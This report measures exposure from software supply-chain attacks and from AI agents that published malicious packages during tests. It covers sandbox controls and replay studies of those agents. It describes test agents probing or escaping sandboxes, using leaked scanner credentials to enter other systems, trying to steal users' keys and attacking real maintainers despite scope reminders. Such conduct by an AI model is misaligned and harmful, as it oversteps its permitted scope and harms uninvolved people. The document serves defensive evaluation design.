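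A developer that keeps complete logs of what its agents publish can report a harmful package as soon as it goes up, without waiting for a scanner to find it. This nearly eliminates the first two waits and leaves the one that PyPI has measured. The logs would also include packages that nobody else had detected, which registry data cannot. But someone has to read the logs during the test, and Anthropic did not know that Mythos 5 was online when the model published mlflow-ui.

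## Downloads before removal

Exposure, the number of machines or people that receive a harmful item before its removal, depends on how often people install a package as well as how long it is available. Two harmful packages can therefore stay on a registry for about the same time and reach very different numbers of machines. The package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI ran on 15 hosts in under an hour. In September 2025, users downloaded an attacker's versions of chalk, debug and 16 other popular npm packages an estimated 2.6 million times within a few hours.

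### What a download count contains

A registry's download count includes every fetch of a package's files, whether by a person running an install command or by an automated build system, mirror or security scanner. The risk is different for each. A mirror normally stores the files without running them. A scanner may run them, but usually on a machine set aside for hostile code. A build system runs them for actual use, often with access to passwords or tokens.

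The download count is higher than the number of machines that downloaded a package if any machine downloaded it more than once. Many build systems start from a clean machine each time, so one busy project can account for hundreds of downloads a day.

Company caches have the opposite effect, because the registry counts one download no matter how many employees then receive the saved copy. Saved copies also remain after the registry removes a package. NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, records that the owner of the debug package published new versions on September 13, 2025, five days after the attack, partly to replace bad copies in private registries.

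A single download can also expose many people. The malware in chalk and debug was meant to run in web browsers. A developer who built a website with an infected version could have passed the malware on to every visitor, as Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025) explains.

Automated traffic can make up most of a package's download count. *Download pumping*, by the security company Tenable, describes a malicious npm package, ambar-src, that passed 50,000 downloads in three days. Tenable attributes the inflated total to mirrors and analysis bots, which fetch each new version automatically. The attackers attracted this traffic on purpose to make the package look established.

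Analysts can sometimes separate mirror downloads from other downloads, as CERT.at did for files that PyPI had removed. Scanner downloads are harder to separate, because a scanner that installs a package normally looks much like any other user. This difficulty matters most when counts are small. For example, the 28 downloads of the malicious crate finch-rust could all have come from bots.

### From time online to exposure

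Suppose that r(t) is the number of machines per hour that install the harmful version at time t, and that T is the dwell time. Then

exposure = ∫ r(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

Exposure is the install rate added up over the time the package is available. If the rate is steady, exposure is r × T, so a package that 50 new machines install each hour reaches 150 machines in three hours.

For a hijacked package, outsiders seldom know r. They usually know R, the rate at which people downloaded the package before the attack, and can use it for a rough estimate:

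harmful downloads ≈ R × T × s

Here s is the share of downloads that fetch the bad version, and it is normally well below one. Projects with a lock file keep the version they already have, and others need an older release series that the attacker may not have touched. A bad version mainly reaches people who do a fresh install and accept the newest release. SANS, a security training organisation, noted after the axios attack that lock files had protected the organisations that used them. R × T is therefore usually an upper limit on downloads of the bad version.

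### chalk and debug

On September 8, 2025, an attacker tricked the programmer Josh Junon into giving up access to his npm account and published malicious versions of 18 packages that he helped to maintain. They included chalk, which adds colour to text in a terminal, and debug, which prints messages that help programmers find faults. In *We Got Lucky*, an account for the security company Aikido, Eriksen (2025) put the normal downloads of the 18 packages at about 2.6 billion a week, which is about 15.5 million an hour.

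Wiz, a cloud security company, gives a window of about two hours, from 13:16 to roughly 15:15 UTC. At the normal rate, there would have been 31 million downloads in that time. According to Eriksen, JFrog, another security company, estimated that about 2.6 million downloads were of the malicious versions. On these figures, s was about 8%.

This estimate is rough. Eriksen does not explain how JFrog reached it, and the two lists of packages may differ, since JFrog's *New compromised packages identified in largest npm attack in history* adds several packages to the original 18. The window is uncertain too. BeyondMachines, a security news site, reports that Junon acknowledged the attack at 15:15, so npm probably removed some packages later than that. Junon couldn't remove them himself because the attacker had locked him out of his account for nearly 12 hours.

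Reports also differ on how quickly npm removed the packages. Semgrep's *chalk, debug and color on npm compromised in new supply chain attack* (2025) states that npm removed many of them in under an hour, while NVD states that npm removed debug "over the course of the day". If the average package was available for four hours, s was closer to 4%.

The 2.6 million downloads also went to fewer than 2.6 million machines. Several of the 18 packages depend on one another, so a single install could fetch a handful of them and count as multiple downloads.

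Wiz looked for the malicious code itself in the cloud environments it monitors. Before the attack, 99% of them contained at least one of the targeted packages. Afterwards, at least 10% contained the malicious code. An environment can hold many machines, so the 10% figure shows how widely the code spread among organisations, not how many machines had it. It is still better evidence than a download count that the code reached real systems, because a download by a mirror or scanner would not put the code into another company's cloud.

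The attack is also close to a controlled comparison of package names, because one attacker put the same malware into all 18 packages on the same day. The most popular package, ansi-styles, had 371 million weekly downloads according to the United Nations University (UNU), and the least popular, backslash, had 0.26 million according to BeyondMachines. At those rates, two hours would bring up to 4.4 million downloads of ansi-styles and about 3,100 of backslash, a more than 1,400-fold difference. Semgrep's researchers saw no downloads for some of the less popular packages, but they couldn't confirm this after npm removed them.

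### axios

Programmers use axios, another npm package, to exchange data with websites and other online services. On March 31, 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions. Tafani-Dereeper (2026) reports in *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* that they were available between 00:21 and 03:25 UTC, and that axios is normally downloaded over 100 million times a week. About 174,000 other packages depend on axios, so many people who received a malicious version may not have requested axios directly.

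At 100 million downloads a week, just over three hours would bring about 1.8 million. CyberScoop's *Attack on axios software developer tool threatens widespread compromises* quotes a lower estimate of approximately 600,000 from Joshua Wright of the SANS Institute, who based it on how long the bad versions were online, not on a count from npm. His estimate would make s about a third. But 600,000 is also almost exactly one hour of normal downloads, so Wright may have assumed a shorter window instead of allowing for lock files.

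Even the normal download rate is disputed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported almost 300 million weekly downloads, which would raise the upper limit to about 5.5 million. The 600,000 figure is therefore at most a guide to the order of magnitude.

Downloads also vary with the time of day. The axios attack began on a Monday evening in New York and in the middle of the night in Europe, when fewer programmers there were at work. The attack on chalk and debug began on a Monday morning in New York and in the afternoon in Europe. An hourly rate averaged over a week is therefore probably too high for axios and too low for chalk and debug.

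### Microsoft's Agent Framework

On November 17, 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of agent-framework, the PyPI package for Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*, TechRadar). According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, users could install a malicious release from 20:35 to roughly 21:20 UTC, and the package normally has about 190,000 downloads a month.

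Aikido does not say how many times the bad releases were downloaded, but warns that with so many users "even a 45-minute window adds up". At the normal rate of about 264 downloads an hour, 45 minutes comes to about 200 downloads. Projects pinned to an earlier version would lower that number, while mirrors and scanners fetching the new releases would raise it.

Scanners could account for a noticeable part of a total as small as 200 downloads. If each bad release attracted as many scanners as mlflow-ui did, they would account for about 30 downloads. In the axios attack, 30 extra downloads would have made no visible difference. Even 200 downloads could be serious, since Aikido says that any build system that installed a bad release ran the malware with all of the job's access.

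### The name and the clock

| Package | Window | Normal downloads | Normal rate × window | Reported reach of the bad version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mlflow-ui (PyPI, July 2026) | Under an hour | None, as the package was new | Not applicable | 15 hosts |
| chalk, debug and 16 others (npm, September 2025) | About two hours, possibly longer | 2.6 billion a week | 31 million | About 2.6 million downloads, JFrog's estimate |
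| axios (npm, March 2026) | About three hours | 100 million a week, or almost 300 million | 1.8 million, or 5.5 million | About 600,000 downloads, Wright's estimate |
| agent-framework (PyPI, November 2026) | About 45 minutes | 190,000 a month | 200 | No published figure |

JFrog's estimate of downloads for chalk, debug and the other npm packages is about 170,000 times the number of hosts that ran mlflow-ui. Time online explains little of the difference. Even if machines could install mlflow-ui only in the 18 minutes before PyPI quarantined it, the npm packages' two-hour window was less than seven times as long. The counts also measure different things, since one machine can make many downloads. But if every affected machine had made 100 downloads, the npm attack would still have reached 26,000 machines, or about 260 times as many per minute online as mlflow-ui.

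Most of the remaining difference comes from the package names. Many thousands of projects already had instructions to install chalk or debug, but no project outside the exercise is known to have had instructions to install mlflow-ui. The real MLflow was downloaded 778,000 times on the day of the incident, or roughly 9,700 times every 18 minutes. If 8% of those downloads had fetched a bad version, there would have been nearly 800 harmful downloads even with the same quick response from PyPI.

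Fast removal therefore matters far more for some packages than for others. By Wright's estimate, the bad versions of axios were downloaded about 3,300 times for each minute they stayed up, while mlflow-ui reached less than one new host per minute. Removing the axios versions after 18 minutes would have prevented about 90% of their downloads, but the remaining 59,000 or so would still have far exceeded the number of hosts mlflow-ui reached.

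A test agent with a new account can publish only under an unused name. To reach the users of an established package, it needs a maintainer's credentials or approval. The attempts to steal RubyGems users' keys and to get malware into myNetwork could therefore each have exposed more people than all of the roughly 2,000 packages that OpenAI's agents uploaded, depending on whose key or which project was involved.

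### Whether new packages reach only scanners

This comparison could suggest that a test agent's new package is nearly harmless because only scanners will install it. There are good reasons to think so. No existing project depends on a new package, so no build system will fetch it as a routine update. Anthropic believes all 15 hosts in the PyPI case belonged to security vendors, and many of the RubyGems packages had few or no downloads.

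Scanners are also supposed to run hostile code. According to Sharma, StepSecurity runs each package in a new, isolated environment and destroys the environment afterwards. The environment contains no customer data and no passwords for the company's systems, and a monitor records every outgoing connection. Malware that runs there gives the company evidence and does no damage. These installs can also reduce harm, because a scanner that recognises malware can alert the registry before other people install it.

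The package reached only professionals, but one of the 15 scanners leaked credentials that let Mythos 5 into the scanner vendor's live database. Sharma argues that a scanner can't protect itself by avoiding packages without a reputation, because its job is to install unknown ones, so its safety depends on what the code can reach once it runs.

One host in 15 is about 7%, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often scanners leak in general. With so few hosts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 32%, even if these vendors are typical. It is also uncertain whether all 15 were scanners. In July, Anthropic had described only one of them as a scanner, and it later said it believed the others were too.

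The argument also depends on how quickly the registry removes the package. Scanners look for new uploads and install them within minutes, whereas people usually take longer because they need a reason to install an unfamiliar package. PyPI explains that some attackers supply that reason by sharing a new package with people they hope will install it. A misleading name such as mlflow-ui can also attract real users if the package stays up.

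A package that few people want can still collect many downloads if it stays up long enough. The credential-stealing package that was on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 had 37,100 downloads, only about 28 a day, and mirrors and scanners may have made most of them. If they made nine out of ten, about 3,700 downloads still came from elsewhere, many times more than the roughly 200 that Microsoft's package would have received in 45 minutes of normal traffic.

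## Compromise after installation

A harmful package does little damage on a machine that holds nothing useful. Of the 15 hosts that ran mlflow-ui, only one is known to have given Mythos 5 a way into another system. Criminals' attacks on registries have led to far more downstream compromise, meaning unauthorised access or further infection after a harmful package runs. Security firms have counted how much can occur when a package is available for a few hours.

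### How one install leads to others

Once the package's code runs, it collects credentials from the machine and sends them to the attacker, who uses them to sign in to other systems. Some credentials give access to private data, and others let the attacker publish new versions of existing packages, which starts the sequence again among the users of those packages. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as it yields more credentials.

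Removing the package keeps new machines out of the cycle, but the stolen credentials work until someone revokes them or they expire.

### Nx

On August 26, 2025, an attacker used a stolen publishing token to put malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software projects, on npm, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity*. The malware copied secrets into new public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts, where anyone could read them. GitHub moved to disable the repositories the next morning.

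GitGuardian (2025), which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 1,346 of these repositories, of which 1,079 contained at least one secret. Infected machines kept publishing secrets for about 15 hours, which may be longer than npm offered the package.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* divides the attack into three phases. The first leaked secrets from more than 1,700 users, including over 2,000 distinct ones that researchers verified. In the second, attackers used the leaked GitHub tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations. In the third, attackers used two compromised accounts to publish more than 500 repositories from a single organisation.

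The second phase took place on August 28 and 29, according to SC Media's *Massive toll of Nx npm supply chain attack examined*. By then, GitHub had already taken down the repositories that exposed the tokens, but Wiz found that almost 90% of the tokens were still valid on the morning of August 28, and almost 80% on the evening of August 29. GitHub then revoked them in bulk, and the share fell to about 5%. Revoking them two days earlier would have interrupted some customers' automated work, but would probably have prevented most of the second phase.

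Few victims could have acted sooner. When Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, the vast majority said this was their first sign of the attack. GitHub later removed the exposed private repositories too, but anyone who had copied the code could keep it.

### The two Shai-Hulud outbreaks

When Wiz published its analysis, almost 100 of the npm tokens stolen in the first phase, or over 40%, still worked. Datadog Security Labs reports that on September 16, three weeks after the Nx attack, attackers used tokens left over from that attack to break into more npm projects. They released a worm called Shai-Hulud. It used each stolen npm token to publish infected versions of the victim's other packages, without the attackers having to direct it (Unit 42, 2025).

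Public counts are better for the second outbreak, which began on November 24, 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites Datadog's figure of 796 infected packages, with over 20 million combined weekly downloads. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* covers more than 12,000 compromised machines, which Wiz considers almost all of them. Entro Security's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* identifies 1,195 organisations from the stolen data.

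Counts of the stolen secrets vary widely. Techzine's *Shai-Hulud 2.0's impact appears vast as NPM ecosystem struggles to cope* gives Wiz's figure of about 400,000 raw secrets. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed 6,943 of the compromised machines and found 294,842 secrets, of which 33,185 were distinct. At least 3,760 of those still worked when GitGuardian tested them, about one for every 78 secrets found and more than one for every two machines.

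The working secrets probably weren't spread evenly across the machines. In GitGuardian's published breakdown, 44% of the machines held more than ten secrets of any kind and about 6% held more than 100, though the text of the full report gives the first figure as about 30%. Build machines made up 59% of the total, and a harmful package can do more damage on them than on many personal computers.

The November worm was also designed to wipe the files in the user's home directory if it could neither spread nor send secrets out. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cautions that the evidence doesn't show that every infection did this. A victim without a backup would have lost any wiped files permanently.

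Removing the infected packages greatly slowed the November outbreak but did not stop it. Victims' machines created more than 25,000 repositories of stolen data on the first day. After npm removed the packages, the machines still created between 100 and 200 a day for a month, or roughly 3,000 to 6,000 in total.

Wiz traced about 5% of these late infections to company registries and caches that still supplied the removed packages. Over 90% came from an infected code editor extension. The extension's registry had withdrawn the infected version on November 26 and restored the previous one, but editors that already had the infected version kept it because there was no newer version to install. On December 24, the extension's developers published a clean version with a higher number, and the editors installed it automatically. Within five days, only a handful of new repositories were appearing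 each day.

The best-documented later theft involved Trust Wallet, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency. On December 25, the company reported that a malicious update to its browser extension had led to thefts of $7 million. Wiz found that the November worm had leaked a GitHub token with broad powers over the company's code, along with credentials for publishing the extension. Trust Wallet then said it had high confidence that the theft was likely related to the outbreak. It promised to cover its users' losses, so the harm to them can be repaired at the company's expense.

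### LiteLLM and Mercor

LiteLLM is a Python package (litellm on PyPI) that connects programs to AI models from many companies. In March 2026, its build system installed a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner. As a result, attackers obtained a publishing token, and on March 24 they uploaded two malicious versions of litellm that collected credentials.

Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. PyPI reports that users could install them for two hours and 32 minutes and downloaded them over 119,000 times. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were live for about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, based on PyPI's public data. The two counts imply fairly similar rates, about 800 and 1,000 downloads a minute, so they differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time. PyPI carried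 out the quarantine and published its timeline nine days after the attack, so I expect its figure to be closer, but it is not clear why Hnyk's differs.

PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of litellm installs at the time fetched the newest version automatically. JFrog estimates that the share for chalk and debug was about 8%, so fixed version numbers protected litellm's users much less.

Estimates of how many organisations this affected are weaker. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports the security company CloudSEK's figures of 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 automated build pipelines. The pipeline figure is more than three times PyPI's estimate of downloads. Company caches could explain some of the gap, but CloudSEK describes its figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification, so they are better read as a count of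 who could have been affected.

Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, is the best-known company to have confirmed a breach. It told Fortune (2026) that it was one of thousands of companies affected. The Record reported that the criminal group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data. A lawsuit filed on April 1 alleges that the breach exposed the personal data of more than 40,000 people, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*.

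In June, Mercor (2026) said its investigation had found that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. It had found no evidence of fraud with that information. Mercor did not say how many people were affected, but the plaintiffs' figure of 40,000 would be under 1% of five million, so both descriptions could be true. Mercor also offered the affected people identity protection, which may help them notice misuse but does not reverse the leak.

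### A key that LiteLLM removed but did not revoke

The second attack on LiteLLM in 2026 began with a leaked key. On May 27, someone at the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company quickly noticed the mistake, removed the file from view and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

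On October 10, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to get into the tool. The tool held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account, which gave the attacker control of all the company's repositories. On October 21 the attacker published a malicious version of litellm. PyPI froze it after an hour and 43 minutes. By then users had downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to a Wiz count reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

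The attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. The package had been unavailable for nearly three hours by then, but among users whose keys had been stolen, only those who had already replaced them were safe. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26.

### How long leaked secrets keep working

Most measurements come from GitGuardian and Wiz, which sell products that help companies find or deal with leaked secrets. Both benefit if customers think the problem is serious, so their figures deserve some caution, although an academic study's results are broadly consistent with them.

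In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had found in public GitHub code in 2022 and confirmed as valid at the time. Over 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier, so owners had revoked fewer than one in ten of the remaining secrets in that year. At that pace, more than half of the secrets that still worked would remain valid after another seven years. Of the secrets found in 2025, 77% still worked. Owners evidently revoke some secrets soon after a leak but leave many others working for years.

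These leaks are mostly accidental, and many of the owners may not know about them. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when owners are notified. They searched about ten million websites for exposed keys, emailed the affected organisations and checked the keys daily for two weeks. In that time, the number of exposures on the sites fell by 50%, but the number of working keys fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After 172 days, 660 still worked.

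Demir and colleagues suggest that some owners may have thought that taking a key off the page was enough. Others may have kept the key because replacing it would interrupt a service, or because it was harmless or unused. The study did not measure how common each reason was. Removing a secret also leaves any copies in place. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that 107 repositories removed exposed credentials after the researchers' disclosure, but the same credentials remained in over 50 forks.

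Revocation can be much faster after a well-known attack, especially if the service that issued the tokens can cancel them itself. Xcitium's *Shai-Hulud NPM Malware Attack Exposes 400,000 Secrets and Underscores Supply Chain Risks* (2025) cites Wiz's finding that over 60% of the npm tokens stolen in the November outbreak still worked in early December. By December 28, fewer than 10% did, but about half of the cloud credentials and more than 200 keys for AI services still worked.

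| Secrets | When tested | Share still working | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub tokens, Nx | Two days after the attack began | Almost 90% | Wiz |
| GitHub tokens, Nx | After GitHub's bulk revocation | About 5% | Wiz |
| npm tokens, second Shai-Hulud outbreak | One to two weeks after it began | Over 60% | Xcitium, citing Wiz |
| npm tokens, second Shai-Hulud outbreak | Five weeks after it began | Under 10% | Wiz |
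| Cloud credentials, second Shai-Hulud outbreak | Five weeks after it began | About 50% | Wiz |
| Keys exposed on websites | 14 days after the first emails to owners | 74% | Demir and colleagues |
| Keys exposed on websites | 172 days after the first emails to owners | 56% | Demir and colleagues |
| Secrets in public code, found in 2025 | By early 2026 | 77% | GitGuardian |
| Secrets in public code, found in 2022 | January 2026 | 64% | GitGuardian |

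Even a low percentage can be dangerous, because one token can be enough for a serious breach. Demir and colleagues found 119 working GitHub tokens that gave access to a total of 9,720 repositories. Some gave access to none, and one gave access to 3,496. Twenty of the 119 allowed their holder to publish packages. The severity of an attack can therefore depend on which few credentials their owners overlook.

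### One host in 15

There is only one public figure for how often a machine that runs a test agent's package leaks credentials that work elsewhere. In the mlflow-ui case, one host in 15 did (6.7%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 32%).

The lower limit of that interval is the leak rate p at which one or more leaks among 15 hosts would have only a 2.5% chance:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.17%

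Its upper limit is the rate at which one leak or none would have only a 2.5% chance:

(1 − p)¹⁵ + 15p(1 − p)¹⁴ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 32%

If a harmful package reached 200 machines, these limits would imply anywhere from less than one leak to about 64, which is too wide a range to plan around.

This interval is calculated as if the 15 hosts were independent of one another and a random sample of the machines that might install such a package. But they were probably all security scanners, and so not a random sample. If several belonged to the same vendor, they probably shared a set-up and were likely to leak or stay safe together. In that case there were fewer than 15 independent results, and the interval should be even wider.

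Ordinary machines are also likely to leak more often than scanners, since their owners don't expect to run hostile code on them. The criminal attacks seem to support this, but they don't show how often ordinary machines leak. For example, GitGuardian found secrets in 80% of the Nx repositories, but the malware created a repository only if it found a working GitHub login. Wiz notes that an unknown number of other users may have run the malware without leaking anything, and these counts don't include them.

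### Packages that publish packages

Time online multiplied by the install rate can give an upper limit on exposure for one package, but not for a package that spreads. Suppose that N machines install the first package, and that each infected machine leads, on average, to R further infections through newly infected packages. The total is then

N × (1 + R + R² + R³ + …)

If R is below 1, the sum is N / (1 − R). If R is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and the outbreak continues to grow until someone stops it or no packages are left to infect.

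R can exceed 1 even if very few machines hold a publishing token, because a popular package has so many users. PyPI counted 119,000 downloads of the malicious litellm versions in March. If each download was to a separate machine, and one machine in 100,000 leaked a token for an equally popular package whose malicious version stayed up as long, R would be about 1.2. Each round would then be larger than the last, and the first package's downloads would be almost useless for estimating the final total.

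A worm can also spread faster than registries remove it. On May 11, 2026, the day the flood of packages at RubyGems began, a criminal group called TeamPCP released the Mini Shai-Hulud worm on npm and PyPI. Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI Packages* reports more than 400 malicious versions of 172 packages within five hours. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* also counts over 170 packages, so early reports of around 400 packages were probably counting versions. In the attacks that Santos-Grueiro studied, the median hijacked release stayed up for 3.1 hours. If registries took that long to remove each malicious version, the worm could publish hundreds more in the meantime.

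Revoking publishing tokens addresses the problem more directly, because it lowers R for every infected package at once. It also helps against attackers who wait before using stolen tokens. The tokens behind the first Shai-Hulud outbreak had been in circulation for three weeks, so a count of infections in the days after the Nx attack would have missed that outbreak.

No published account describes a test agent's package spreading by itself, but an agent can carry out the same steps as a worm. Mythos 5 used the scanner's credentials to enter another system and then worked on a second package, and OpenAI's agents tried to steal RubyGems users' keys. A developer can therefore treat the install count of its agent's package as an upper limit on the harm only if it can show that no install exposed a credential that still works.

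## Controls on the test environment

The developer or evaluator running a test decides what the agent can reach, so controls on the test environment can prevent harm that nobody could undo later. Once an agent has published a package, its developer depends on registries, scanners and strangers to limit the damage. Several test environment controls were missing or failed in 2026. Anthropic and AISI have since replayed parts of their own incidents to find out what would have stopped Mythos 5.

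### No internet route

An agent that can't reach PyPI or GitHub can't publish there, whatever it believes about its environment. Even an isolated test machine normally needs one outside connection, because it has to exchange messages with the model, which runs on its developer's servers. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to allow only this connection and to keep the keys for it outside the test environment, where the agent can't access them.

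Checking the connection before each run would catch a mistake like the one at Irregular, but might miss an unknown flaw like the one that OpenAI's models exploited. Anthropic therefore also asks evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox (the isolated environment) and then try to escape, before testing begins. They should do this offline and under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

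Misconfiguration may be a more common problem than sandbox escape. Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found no model that had broken out of its sandbox to reach outside resources. It did find various misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems.

Models also differ widely in how often they test a boundary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the September assessment that covers the PyPI run, describes simulated programming tasks that an agent could not finish without probing or breaking its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, and the newer Opus 5 in 15%. Mythos 5.1, also newer, never tried. These were ordinary software and data tasks, so a developer can't assume that only cybersecurity tests need a strong boundary.

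### The case for realistic tests

Isolating a test from the internet makes it less realistic, which is why AISI connected its own. Isolation can also make a model's behavior harder to interpret. In AISI's later simulated tests, Järviniemi and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool outputs were fabricated. The researchers left it out of the main results of their replays because it might behave differently on a network it believed was real.

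Much of the realism AISI wanted did not require a live connection. The agents could have downloaded the tools AISI wanted them to have from a local copy. Evaluators can also simulate the people an agent might deceive. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which a model could attack an open-source maintainer, none of which put a real maintainer at risk.

The software developer Simon Willison, responding to Anthropic's first report in July, called tests of this kind "a spectacularly risky business" and urged every AI laboratory to watch its sandboxes closely. According to Anthropic, open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber testing in July but no longer is. AISI says that staff must now actively justify it. Isolation seems the right default. AISI's public summary gives no estimate of how much an offline test would have understated the models' abilities, and a student and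 a maintainer who had no say in the open connection bore some of its consequences.

### Approved destinations and read-only copies

An evaluator can let the agent reach only a list of approved sites, which is a compromise between a sealed network and an open one. Such a list could have kept AISI's agent away from the file-transfer service it used to send messages to strangers. It would have been less effective at preventing harm on GitHub, which is an obvious place to download security tools but also lets anyone with an account post. If the agent can write to an approved site, the evaluator also has to restrict what it can do there.

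AISI used fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations but had not yet built them into its cyber ranges, so its July test is not evidence against such restrictions.

A read-only copy of a registry inside the test network separates reading from writing more cleanly, because the agent can install packages from it but has nowhere to publish its own. This would have met AISI's stated need for tools. It would have worked less well in Anthropic's PyPI exercise, where publishing a package may have been the intended solution. A private registry that accepted uploads inside the test network would have allowed that solution without exposing anyone outside.

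The evaluator can fill the copy by loading all the packages in advance or by using a package proxy, a server that fetches packages from the public registry whenever the agent asks for them. A proxy has to connect to both the test network and the outside world, so it needs the same protection as the rest of the boundary. In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026, a package proxy failed as a barrier. A copy loaded in advance needs no outside connection during the test, but it goes out of date and may lack a tool that the agent needs.

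### No publishing credentials

Evaluators can also withhold the accounts and tokens that an agent needs to publish. On an open network, this tends to delay an agent rather than stop it. Mythos 5 obtained a PyPI account by itself, although this took most of its run, and agents in AISI's test used a GitHub token that another agent had left publicly accessible.

The delay is still useful. In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 often did not complete its attack, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning was a practical barrier, such as failing to get an account. The same was true of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The other five models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that the first three models might attack more often where attacking is easier. Withholding credentials from such a model therefore helps prevent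 attacks, but it will probably help less with each more capable successor.

Evaluators also have to check the credentials inside the exercise. Mythos 5 first reached the internet with credentials it found in the simulated company's network. Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), recommends giving agents limited permissions and short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

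### Written scope

The prompts in Anthropic's incidents set no scope and wrongly described the agents as offline. Anthropic now wants evaluators to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat whatever it finds online as fake.

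Telling a model that access is prohibited can restrain it more than evidence that its target is real. Anthropic replayed an exercise in which Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In unmodified replays, the model acted against the company's website in about 69% of runs. Adding a record that showed the business was years old made almost no difference (67%). A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in most of those runs the model only read data. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero.

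An agent also needs a way to finish or stop within its scope. In the most serious AISI run, the wrong instructions had ruled out the intended way in. Anthropic now asks evaluators to confirm beforehand that each task can be solved.

Evaluators can also let the agent end a broken task. Anthropic replayed a run in which an unreleased research model had attacked outsiders after its assigned target shut down. In the replays, the instructions let the model stop without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When the replay began at the point where the model found its target gone, it stopped within four turns every time. When the replay began later, while the model was debating whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns in 40% of runs. In another incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a configuration error kept the command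 from working. It tried seven more times during the run and also broke into a stranger's machine. A working stop command takes little effort to provide, and these cases suggest that evaluators should test it before each run.

### Replays of the PyPI and GitHub runs

In a replay, researchers take the record of a run up to a chosen point, change something in it, and let the model continue. Another model imitates the tools' responses, so nothing reaches the real internet. Researchers can use replays to test whether a control would have changed what the agent did next. However, the imitation may be imperfect, and the record the agent continues from already includes its earlier misbehaviour.

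Anthropic replayed the PyPI run from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder was three turns old. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. It saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

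In other replays, Mythos 5 abandoned its original upload plan when a single line in the latest tool output identified the host as live on the public internet. In 22% of those replays, however, it looked for a simulated registry to upload the package to instead. This is better than attacking a real registry, but a model that has already mistaken the internet for a simulation might make the same mistake about the next registry.

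AISI's October replays were much less encouraging. Järviniemi and colleagues started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious change to the project on GitHub. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's own summary of its earlier work, saying that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. Yet with only about four, the model said more often than not, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

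The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack. It still did so in three of 25 replays.

| Replay | What the researchers added | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, PyPI run | Nothing | 0% stopped |
| Anthropic, PyPI run | Scope reminder, last thing read | 90% stopped |
| Anthropic, PyPI run | Scope reminder, one turn old | 55% stopped |
| Anthropic, PyPI run | Scope reminder, two turns old | 45% stopped |
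| Anthropic, PyPI run | Scope reminder, three turns old | 40% stopped |
| Anthropic, PyPI run | Notice that the host was live | 0% used the original route, 22% looked for a simulated one |
| AISI, GitHub run | 16 clarifications in the summary | None of 25 stopped |
| AISI, GitHub run | The same, plus an instruction not to attack | 22 of 25 stopped (88%) |

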